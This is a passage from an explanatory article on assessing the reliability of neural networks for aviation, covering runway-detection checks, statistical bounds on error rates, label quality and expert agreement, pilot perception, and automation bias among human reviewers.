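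The check first finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners. It then calculates where the surveyed corners of the real runway would appear in an image taken from that position. If the calculated and predicted corners differ by much more than the stated uncertainties allow, the system rejects the output. In one image the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and no possible aircraft position fitted all four corners. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into their validation images, the check clearly separated the faulty predictions from the normal ones. Every image had been cropped to contain the whole runway, so the experiment did not cover cases in which the network mistakes something else for a runway.

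Another approach is to attach a safety margin to every output. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the margin from the errors on a separate set of calibration images. In a simple version, a user who accepts a 10% risk gets boxes large enough to enclose the true runway in about 90% of new images, provided these resemble the calibration images. But the guarantee is an average, so it doesn't identify the images in the other 10%, which are the ones a reviewer would want to see.

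A monitor can also base its flags on the image instead of the network's answer. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a monitor that measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, level of detail and number of edges, and flags the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Such a monitor might catch an error that the network makes with high confidence on a very dark picture, but it will also flag dark pictures for which the network's answer is correct.

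### The errors that no flag catches

Suppose a holding-position sign is half covered in snow, and the network classifies it as a direction sign with a confidence of 0.97. If the visible half resembles a direction sign, the network may assign the same wrong class to 990 of DEM's 1,000 altered copies, and DEM then accepts the output. Predicted uncertainty won't help if the training images contained too few such signs for the network to learn its high error rate on them. The image's brightness and colours may also be ordinary.

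Geometric checks have a similar limitation. Valentin and colleagues note that their check gets weaker as the errors in the four corners become more alike, and that it can't detect the fault at all if the errors are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network marks the corners of a neighbouring runway of the same size, the four points are perfectly consistent with each other, but the calculated position is wrong.

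A better flag won't solve this completely, because it has access to the image and the network's calculations but not to the right answer. If a wrong output looks the same as many correct ones in everything the flag measures, any threshold strict enough to catch it will also catch the correct ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* calls failures on images much like the training images "in-distribution errors" and notes that engineers can rarely explain them. Using several different flags together should catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. To find the remaining errors, somebody has to compare unflagged outputs with an independent source of truth, such as a trustworthy label, a position measured by another sensor, or a pilot's own reading of the sign.

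### Estimating the error rate from flagged and unflagged outputs

Suppose an automatic check flags 500 of the company's 10,000 outputs. The pilots review all 500 and find 40 errors. They also review 500 outputs drawn at random from the 9,500 unflagged ones and find one error.

The flagged outputs have an error rate of 8%, but this is a poor estimate of the network's overall error rate because the check selected outputs that were doubtful. Dividing the 40 errors by all 10,000 outputs gives 0.4%, but this assumes that every unflagged output is correct. A proper estimate scales up the result of the random sample. The pilots reviewed 500 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs, so each one represents 9,500 ÷ 500 = 19 outputs, and the one error they found represents about 19 errors. The estimated total is 40 + 19 = 59 errors, or 0.59% of all outputs.

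This estimate is rough because almost a third of it comes from a single image. At 95% confidence, the total could be anywhere from about 41 to 143 errors, or 0.4% to 1.4%. If the pilots had found no error among the unflagged outputs, the estimate would have been 40, although there could easily have been 50 more. The pilots have already examined every flagged output, so all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones, and any extra reviewing time is best spent on those. If the pilots reviewed 1,500 of them and found three errors, the estimate would still be 59, but the range would narrow to roughly 45 to 95.

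The random sample also shows what share of errors the flag catches, which in this example is about 40 of 59, or 68%. A company that sent only flagged outputs to its pilots could not calculate this share. It might also mistake a drop in flagged errors for an improvement. If a new version of the network produced only 20 errors among its flagged outputs, the network might be making fewer mistakes, or making the same number with more confidence.

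### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company has a much better network, and reviewers examine all 10,000 outputs without finding an error. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the network gets each image wrong with probability p, and the images are independent, the chance of no errors in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 images, the limit is 0.03%, or three errors in 10,000.

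The limit means that a network with an error rate of 0.03% or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 0.03% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what else is known about the network. If the reviewers do find errors, the same binomial calculation gives a higher limit: about 0.047% for one error in 10,000 images, 0.063% for two and 0.17% for ten. If they find no errors in a random sample of 500 images, the limit is 0.6%. The rule also applies to the flags. DEM caught 99% of 452 adversarial frogs, but even if it had caught all of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would have been 0.7%.

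The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every error. In practice they miss some, particularly when errors are rare. If they catch only 80%, the test is equivalent to a perfect review of 8,000 images, and the upper limit rises to 3 ÷ 8,000 = 0.0375%. This correction is small, but it is valid only if the company knows the 80% figure and the figure applies to every kind of error. If pilots never recognise one kind of error in a still image, such errors could be common and the review would still find none.

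Similarity between images weakens the result far more. Suppose the 10,000 images are video frames from 200 approaches of 50 frames each. Consecutive frames show the same runway in the same light, so the network will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Survey statisticians account for this with an effective sample size, n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of images and m is the number of frames per approach. The correlation ρ is 0 if frames from one approach are no more alike than frames from different approaches, and 1 if the network always gets either every frame in an approach right or every frame wrong.

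| Correlation between frames of one approach (ρ) | Effective number of images | Approximate 95% upper limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1,695 | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 392 | 0.77% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the limit six times as high. The company can't measure the correlation from a test with no errors, because it would need to see whether errors occur together. Unless it has other evidence, it should probably assume the worst case and count approaches instead of frames. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about software testing in general. Ignoring correlation makes little difference in some cases, but in the worst case ignoring even a very slight correlation leads to dangerously optimistic claims.

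The certification set of Durand and colleagues has 3,488 images from nine flights. If the images were independent and experts found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.09%. If each flight counted as a single observation, the limit would be 28%. The correct limit is presumably somewhere in between. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* expanded 2,212 test images into 33,180 by adding fog, blur and other faults at several strengths. This helps show how fog affects the detector, but the enlarged set still contains the same 79 runways.

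### From errors per image to failures per flight hour

Aviation requirements limit how often a system may fail per flight hour or per approach, while a review of images measures errors per image. Converting one rate to the other depends on how errors are distributed over time. Suppose a runway detector processes 800 images during the last 80 seconds of an approach, at ten images a second, and gets 0.03% of images wrong. If its errors are independent, about one approach in five will include at least one wrong image. If its errors always last for a whole approach, every image will be wrong on about one approach in 3,300, and the other approaches will have no errors.

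An isolated error may do no harm. In the landing system of Durand and colleagues, a tracker follows the runway corners between images, and a health monitor checks for sudden jumps, implausible shapes and the wrong runway. These components can filter out a single bad image much more easily than a persistent error. The company therefore has to define failure for a whole approach, for example as wrong guidance for more than two seconds, and then count approaches. If the system fails on one approach in 10,000, and flights average two hours with one approach each, it fails on average once in 20,000 flight hours.

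By the rule of three, Durand and colleagues would need 30,000 approaches without a failure to show by testing alone that their detector meets its limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. Xwing, the company that developed the detector, had a cargo airline with 35 aircraft making more than 400 flights a week, so it could in principle have recorded that many landings in about a year and a half. The same hazard analysis sets a limit of one in 10 million approaches for level B failures and one in a billion for level A. The airline would need more than 1,400 years of flights to demonstrate the level B limit and about 144,000 years for level A.

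*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing can't feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). The paper's example uses a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights and a program that runs ten times a second. Each flight involves 360,000 inputs, so p can't be larger than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that just met the requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

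Butler and Finelli pointed out that faster testing can help if a system receives few inputs in service and a computer can test each one very quickly. But somebody also has to decide whether each answer is correct, which they noted often takes longer than running the program. Expert review is an extreme case. To show an error rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per image, reviewers would have to find no errors in about 10¹⁵ images, which would take more than 300 million years of work at ten seconds an image.

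They also examined whether engineers could predict the reliability of the final version from a steady record of finding and fixing faults. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take an expected 340,000 years. A company that retrains its network after every review and plots the falling error rate would face the same difficulty. The graph may well show progress, but the company would be guessing if it extended the trend by ten orders of magnitude.

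### Redundancy, prior evidence and statistical certificates

In a redundant system, each component can be less reliable than the whole, but how much less depends on whether the components fail independently. Suppose three programs vote, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli don't accept the assumption of independence. Without it, the hourly failure probability in their example could be anything from zero to about 1%. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

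Testing can't easily show whether two versions fail independently either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours, a team could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. It might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one. Comparing two dissimilar networks has the same problem if both learned from similar images. Combining a camera with satellite navigation or a radio landing aid is more promising, since fog that blinds the camera does not affect a satellite signal. Durand and colleagues can allow their detector one failure in 10,000 approaches partly because of this kind of design, and testing can confirm that rate. The claim for the complete system still depends on an argument that the sensors won't fail together.

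Prior evidence can also provide confidence. In a Bayesian assessment, an assessor uses everything known about the system before the test to assign probabilities to different failure rates, then updates them with the test results. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of one in 100,000 approaches and 10% to a rate of one in 1,000. After 3,000 approaches without a failure, the probability of the lower rate rises to 99.4%. The rule of three alone would show only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

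The result depends heavily on the prior. If the assessor instead gives the 10% to a rate of one in 10,000, the same test raises the probability of the lower rate only from 90% to 92%, because a system with either rate would probably complete 3,000 approaches without a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference is a more cautious technique. The assessor states only those beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them. Salako extends the technique to tests with correlated results and proves a conservative limit on the probability of failure. The technique makes the assumptions explicit and protects against overconfidence, but somebody still has to justify the initial beliefs. A record of safe service with an earlier version might support them, if the new network is similar enough.

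The most ambitious recent proposal is *Bounding the Black Box*, by Levy, one of DEM's developers, and Perl (2026). They suggest that a regulator first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that a network must withstand. A statistical tool called RoMA then makes many slightly altered copies of an image, as DEM does, but records the highest score that any wrong class receives on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to do so, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong class would score high enough to cause a failure. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of one class and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

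RoMA fits a curve to the test scores, so it can estimate the probability of failures much rarer than any that occurred in the test. But a probability of one in a billion lies in the extreme tail of the curve, where a slight departure from the normal distribution can change the estimate enormously. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. This is encouraging for moderate probabilities, but it doesn't test the method at one in a billion. They acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow region in which the network fails badly, and that the formal guarantee is lost if the scores aren't normally distributed. For their main example, an emergency braking system for cars, they describe how the procedure would work but give no measured results.

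The method also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly and measures how stable those answers are, so the snow-covered sign that the network misreads every time would never enter the calculation. The Hoeffding step brings back the problem that Butler and Finelli described. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate the required number of images in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the standard formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, roughly 500 million times as many as a test that counts failures and finds none would need.

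## How good is an expert's judgement as the standard of correctness?

A company can count its network's errors only if it knows the right answers. If pilots supply those answers, they may make mistakes, such as misreading a taxiway letter, or disagree, perhaps about whether a half-covered sign is readable. Sometimes the image doesn't contain the answer, as when a photograph shows a runway of unknown size and the pilots are asked how far away it is. A second pilot may catch a misreading, and discussion may settle a disagreement, but adding more pilots can't supply information missing from the image.

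### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used confident learning to find suspicious ones. In this method, a network predicts the class of items it was not trained on. The method compares these predictions with the given labels to estimate how often labellers confuse one class with another, and flags the items for which the predictions most strongly favour a different class. Five online workers then judged each flagged item, or each of a sample in the largest collections. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

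About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches, and averaged at least 3.3%. The true average is probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the method didn't flag. Some of the workers' corrections were also wrong, even when the workers all agreed.

In ImageNet, the team found 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000 images. For 1,428 of them, most workers agreed on the class that the method suggested, so the original labeller had probably made a mistake. For 598, the workers reached no majority. Another 597 images showed both the original and the suggested class, and 293 showed neither. A more careful labeller would therefore have prevented only about half of these errors.

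The label error rate for airport signs is probably closer to the rate for digits than to the rate for sketches, but even 0.15% would matter. The company's 10,000 images would then include 15 wrong labels, while a network that is right 99.9% of the time would make ten mistakes. If the wrong labels and the mistakes fell on different images, the company would see 25 mismatches, most of them caused by wrong labels, and measure an accuracy of 99.75%. Image networks have improved greatly since 2021, so wrong labels now account for a larger share of the apparent errors wherever developers still use the old labels.

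Wrong labels can also make the worse of two networks look better. Northcutt and colleagues found that large networks reproduced the labellers' systematic mistakes more often than small ones did. Balduzzi and colleagues worried about systematic mistakes in the labels of their runway images. If annotators always mark the edge of a runway slightly too far to the left, the network learns to do the same, and the error doesn't lower its score because the test labels have the same bias.

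### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two pilots can agree on most images without being much use as judges, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the two agree. The chance level, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same mix of answers as before but paid no attention to the images. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two pilots judge whether the signs in 200 images are readable:

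| | Pilot B: readable | Pilot B: unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A: readable | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Pilot A: unreadable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The pilots agree on 180 of the 200 images, so p_o is 0.90. Each calls 90% of the signs readable, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 90%. The pilots agree on only ten of the 30 images that at least one of them found unreadable.

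Kappa also depends on the mix of images. If each pilot had called half the signs unreadable and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.8. A company that wants to compare two pairs of reviewers should therefore give them the same images. For grades that have an order, such as minor, major and hazardous, a weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. But no version of kappa can show that the reviewers are right, because two pilots who learned the same wrong meaning for a sign would still agree on it.

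### Voting, adjudication and the Dawid–Skene model

Direct evidence on how pilots settle such disagreements is lacking, so the best comparison comes from medicine. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a five-step scale. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, cite earlier studies with kappas of only 0.40 to 0.65 between graders. In their own study, three retina specialists graded 1,958 images separately. The specialists then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus.

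Krause and colleagues treated the consensus as the right answer. By that standard, the individual specialists found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and they found the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. If three graders missed cases independently at those rates, a majority vote would find between about 87% and 89%, so the specialists apparently overlooked different things. Discussion is most useful then, because whoever noticed a detail can point it out to the others, as happened with the taxi in the ImageNet panel.

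The specialists' consensus differed from the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists on 193 images. The most common reason, in 36% of cases, was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as marks from dust on the lens. Some disagreements among the specialists arose because a few of them, when grading a related condition, had counted deposits up to twice as far out as the study's rules allowed. Pilots could easily disagree in the same way about how much of a sign has to be visible before the network should report it, and a written definition would settle that faster than a vote on each image.

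Better labels also let the team see an improvement in its network that the majority vote had mostly hidden. Measured against the majority vote, the network hardly got better at detecting mild or worse disease when it was given sharper images. Measured against the adjudicated labels, its score rose from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The team didn't need to adjudicate every image. It used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose the network's settings and trained it on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades.

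The consensus also has weaknesses. The specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so a wrong grade stood if all three had given it. They were also measured against a consensus that they had helped to form, which probably makes them look more accurate than they are. Doctors generally need stereoscopic images or a depth scan to diagnose diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina. The specialists had neither, so they had to rely on visible deposits as an indirect sign of it.

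If a company has too many disputed images to discuss, it can estimate how reliable each reviewer is and weight the votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Their model assigns each reviewer a table of error rates, which shows how often the reviewer gives each possible answer for each true class. Because the true classes are unknown, the calculation starts with the majority votes as provisional answers. It uses these to estimate each reviewer's error rates, then uses the rates to recalculate the probability of each class for every image. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

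Suppose the calculation has converged on estimates that holding-position signs appear in 30% of the images, that pilots A and B each miss 40% of them, and that pilot C misses 5%. When there is no such sign, A and B each wrongly report one 2% of the time, and C does so 1% of the time. On one image, C reports a holding-position sign and the other two don't. The relative weight for a sign is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0456, and the weight against is 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0067. Although A and B outvoted C, the probability that C is right is therefore 0.0456 ÷ (0.0456 + 0.0067), or 87%.

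The basic model assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, given the true class. A sign half covered in snow may mislead all three pilots, and the model counts their agreement as evidence of reliability. It also assigns a pilot the same error rate for every sign of a class, whether it is ten metres away in sunshine or barely visible in fog. With only a few holding-position signs in the set, the estimated rates would be very rough. It makes sense to use the model for large numbers of routine labels and save discussion for disputes that could affect safety.

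### What pilots see and miss

Pilots' eyesight has been studied mostly in flight. Andrews (1991), in *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition*, measured how well 24 private and commercial pilots spotted other aircraft. The pilots believed they were in a workload study. Each flew a cross-country route of about 45 minutes with a safety pilot and was supposed to call out any traffic. Three times, a twin-engined Cessna approached on a near-collision course, separated by 500 feet in altitude. The pilots saw it in 36 of 64 encounters, or 56%. The median distance at sighting was just under one nautical mile.

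Andrews fitted the results to a model in which the chance of spotting an aircraft in the next second depends on how large it looks. Leaving out the effect of haze, the rate is

λ = βA / r²,

where A is the visible area of the other aircraft, r is its distance, and β measures how effectively the pilot searches. Andrews estimated β at 17,000. For an aircraft with a visible area of 70 square feet at one nautical mile, this gives a chance of 3.2% per second. If two aircraft close at 240 knots in good visibility, a pilot has only about a one in three chance of having seen the other 12 seconds before a collision. When a collision-avoidance system told pilots where to look, β was about eight times as high.

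Eyesight was usually not what kept pilots from noticing another aircraft sooner. In a separate article, *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition*, Andrews explains that an aircraft on a collision course is normally large enough to see for some time before the pilot notices it. Pilots say that it seems to "pop up out of the sky".

Pilots did worse in a larger study, *Validation of Low-Altitude Detect and Avoid Standards* (2023), by ASSURE, a university research alliance that works for the FAA. Its 59 pilots missed the other aircraft in 155 of 298 encounters between fixed-wing aircraft. The estimate of β was 7,438, less than half of Andrews's value. The two studies used different aircraft and approach angles, and the FAA had not yet reviewed the newer report, so the difference doesn't show that pilots have become less observant.

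These miss rates don't apply directly to a reviewer at a desk, who isn't flying and can study an image for as long as necessary. But a pilot's report of no traffic is weak evidence that there was none. A network that is only as good as pilots at spotting aircraft would also miss a large share of the aircraft.

Pilots misjudge approaches too, particularly at night over dark, featureless ground, when they can see little except the runway lights. An FAA report on these "black hole" approaches describes a general tendency to fly too low, and great variation in how steep the approach seems to pilots. According to a later FAA report, the runway's length and width both contribute. *Perception of Perspective Angles* suggests that pilots who have only the runway's outline to go by may greatly underestimate their distance from it. They then believe they are too high and descend too early. Experience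 may not help much. In *Eye position affects flight altitude in visual approach to landing*, the height of the pilots' eyes in the cockpit changed how high they flew, regardless of expertise.

None of these studies asked pilots to judge approaches from still photographs. But cropping a photograph to the runway removes many of the same cues, so a pilot's opinion that the aircraft is on a three-degree path would be a poor reference label.

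### When the network sees farther or measures finer

*How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot* (Head, 2019) reports the company's claim that its system spots traffic at greater distances than the average pilot. Suppose such a network correctly reports 100 distant aircraft, but the pilots reviewing its output can make out only 60 of them. If the pilots' answers serve as the reference, the other 40 count as false alarms and the network's measured precision is 60%. The developers might respond by raising the confidence threshold, which would make a good system worse. To score the network properly, they would need the recorded positions of all the aircraft.

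Pilots can also see things that a camera misses. During the Florida flight tests of Daedalean's landing system, FAA pilots could see the runway in the evening when the system failed to detect it. An expert on the flight could report that failure, but one who saw only the dark camera images might have called the runway invisible.

The flight tests also show that an image can look correct without revealing the aircraft's distance or height. Balduzzi and colleagues used a runway of 1,829 by 46 metres at Melbourne, Florida, and one of 975 by 23 metres at nearby Sebastian. The smaller runway is almost a half-size copy of the larger one, so it looks nearly the same from half the distance and half the height, apart from its markings and surroundings. No pilot or network can distinguish the two views by the runway's outline alone, so the system looks up the runway's width in a database.

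On one approach, the runway width in the database was slightly wrong, and the system underestimated both its distance from the runway and its height. Someone checking the runway outline on the display could not have noticed the error, because the system uses the stored width only after it has found the outline. If the stored width is 5% too small, the calculated distance is also 5% too short, or about 185 metres at two nautical miles. The approach angle hardly changes, because height and distance shrink together. A pilot who approves the outline therefore confirms the angles but not the distance.

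### Reference labels from geometry and instruments

Software can calculate where a runway should appear in an image from the positions of the camera and the runway. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *LARD* to build the runway dataset that Cappi and colleagues used to study operating conditions. A person marks the four corners of a runway once, as map coordinates, and these can be used to label any number of images. For each synthetic image, the software converts the corners into distances ahead of, beside and below the camera, and then into pixel positions. A corner that lies X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f × X ÷ Z pixels to the side of the image's centre, where f depends on the lens and the image size.

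The same team also took real images from landing videos on the web. The videos didn't give the aircraft's position, so people had to mark the corners by hand. The team included only 103 of these images, compared with more than 16,000 synthetic ones. Daedalean's annotators labelled over 200,000 real images by hand at roughly 20 seconds each, or more than 1,100 hours in total. When Daedalean examined its network's largest apparent errors, it found that at least one was an annotation error and the network had been right.

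Calculated labels also contain errors. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the dataset to about 110,000 images from five sources, including satellite maps and flight simulators. It started from a public database of runway corners, but the coordinates were often several metres off, and each image source placed the same runway slightly differently. With the paper's image settings, the focal length f is about 890 pixels, so a sideways error of three metres moves a corner by less than half a pixel at 6,000 metres but by more than nine pixels at 280 metres.

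To correct this, Bougacha and colleagues took a simulated picture from directly above each end of every runway. A detector found the runway's corners in the picture, and software converted them back into coordinates for that image source. People had labelled the 500 pictures used to train the detector, and could discard pictures with missing markings. The calculated labels therefore still depend on human judgement, but the team could concentrate that judgement on a few clear, close-up views. But accurate labels don't make the images realistic. A network trained only on pictures from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane pictures and poorly on those from the other four sources.

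On real flights, the correct answer has to be measured with instruments. Balduzzi and colleagues compared their system's guidance with GPS positions, which they assumed were accurate to within 10 metres. They measured the approach angle from a point one kilometre beyond the start of the runway. A 10-metre error in height changes that angle by about 0.12 degrees when the aircraft is two nautical miles from the runway, and by about 0.37 degrees at 0.3 nautical miles. On the first approach, the system mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS path. Near the runway, GPS alone was not accurate enough to confirm a difference that small, although the team improved the recorded heights by correcting them with the altitude at touchdown.

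A reference has to be much more accurate than the system it is used to test. If a network's position error is typically three metres and the reference's is ten, and the two errors are independent, the measured difference will be about √(3² + 10²) = 10.4 metres. A perfect network would still differ from the reference by about 10 metres, so the test could barely distinguish the two networks.

Instruments and geometry give better labels than experts do for positions, distances, angles and the outlines of runways. If the company has a survey of an airport's signs and knows where the aircraft was, software can also work out which sign the camera was facing and what was written on it. But the software can't tell whether snow, a parked truck or glare had made the sign unreadable, so the company still needs people to judge legibility.

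People also have to decide which objects the system should report. Bougacha and colleagues trained one network to detect runways slightly outside the landing limits as well as those inside. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, its outputs scored 0.63 when only the runways inside the limits counted as correct answers, and the same outputs scored 0.69 when both kinds did. Geometry is enough to determine that a runway is half a degree outside the limits, but a pilot is better placed to judge whether reporting it would help or distract the crew.

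On two approaches during the Florida flights, the system detected more than one runway, failed to lock on to the intended one and gave no guidance. GPS can show where the aircraft was, but which of two parallel runways is the right one depends on the pilot's intention. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. A map could prove that this was an error, but judging how much it matters takes someone who knows what a crew would be doing at that point in the flight.

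### Why approval of one image says little about its near copies

Even if an output is correct and the pilots agree on it, the network may give a different answer for an image they can't tell apart from the original. The attack that Katz and colleagues used to test DEM changed each pixel by at most 0.5%, or about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

A simplified sign reader shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. A 128 by 128 pixel image in three colours has 49,152 values. Let each value lie between 0 and 1, and each weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 0.005 changes the score by only 0.00005. But if every value changes by this amount in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 49,152 × 0.00005, or about 2.5, which could easily turn a correct answer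 into a wrong one. Real networks have many layers, but they often respond to very small changes in roughly this way.

If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical effect on the score is √49,152 × 0.00005, or about 0.01. Ordinary camera noise is therefore unlikely to produce the worst case, so an attacker has to calculate it. Testing randomly altered copies is also unlikely to find it. If each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^49,152 possible copies, a number with more than 23,000 digits.

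Other changes can occur without an attacker, such as the slight darkening that made the driving network steer into the guardrail. A driver can see such a difference but would ignore it, because it does not change which way the road bends. A pilot who approves a sign reader's output may assume that the network would also read the same sign correctly a moment later, because any person would.

The company can test part of this assumption without asking the pilots again. A small change in brightness doesn't alter what a sign means, so the approved label also applies to brighter or darker copies of the image, and software can check thousands of them. It can also look for signs that the network classifies differently from one video frame to the next. For changes too numerous to sample, Bougacha and colleagues point to work by Kouvaros and colleagues, who applied formal verification to networks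 that locate key points for estimating an aircraft's position. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit can cause a failure. The proof covers only changes that engineers can describe in numbers, and brightness is much easier to describe this way than snow covering half a sign.

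## Do reviewers still catch errors when errors are rare and the network answers first?

A pilot who can read a sign correctly may still approve the network's wrong answer if it is already on the screen and the last 500 answers were right. Psychologists have studied two causes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own check should have contradicted it. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets, which here are the network's errors, when targets are rare.

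An accurate network makes errors rare, and each correct output gives the reviewer another reason to trust the next one. If a runway-sign classifier is right 95% of the time, a pilot reviewing its outputs sees an error about once in 20. At 99.9%, the pilot sees one in 1,000, or about one every 2 hours and 45 minutes at ten seconds per output. A pilot who approved every output without looking would then be right 99.9% of the time but would catch no errors.

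Here too, the evidence comes from other settings: cockpits, hospitals and psychology laboratories.

### When the machine answers first

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios that could lead to omission errors, in which the pilot misses a problem because the automation hasn't pointed it out, and commission errors, in which the pilot follows an automated cue that other information contradicts. A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a sign for which the network drew no box, and a commission error by accepting the network's label when it calls a holding-position sign a direction sign.

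Making the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Requiring reviewers to sign a form is therefore a weak safeguard. When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there, so a reviewer's written reasons for approving an output don't prove that the reviewer checked it.

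Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran a related experiment with 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half of whom had an automated aid. According to Aviation Today (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied on the flight instruments alone.

Radiology is closer to end-of-training review, because radiologists also judge still images. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of assessment categories. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

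| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so part of the gap could come from the images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated and an unusually large share of its suggestions were wrong. A network ready for approval would be wrong much less often, which might make reviewers trust it more.

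*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' performance with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

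On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, however, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Both changes mean that readers called fewer cases suspicious in the second round, and because the AI was always used in that round, its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the order. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers think people may dismiss a false mark but are misled by a missing one. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a related problem with clinicians, who produced more false negatives when the AI withheld its doubtful answers, although its mistakes did less harm overall. For a sign reader, this suggests that pilots are most likely to go wrong on images where the network reports no sign.

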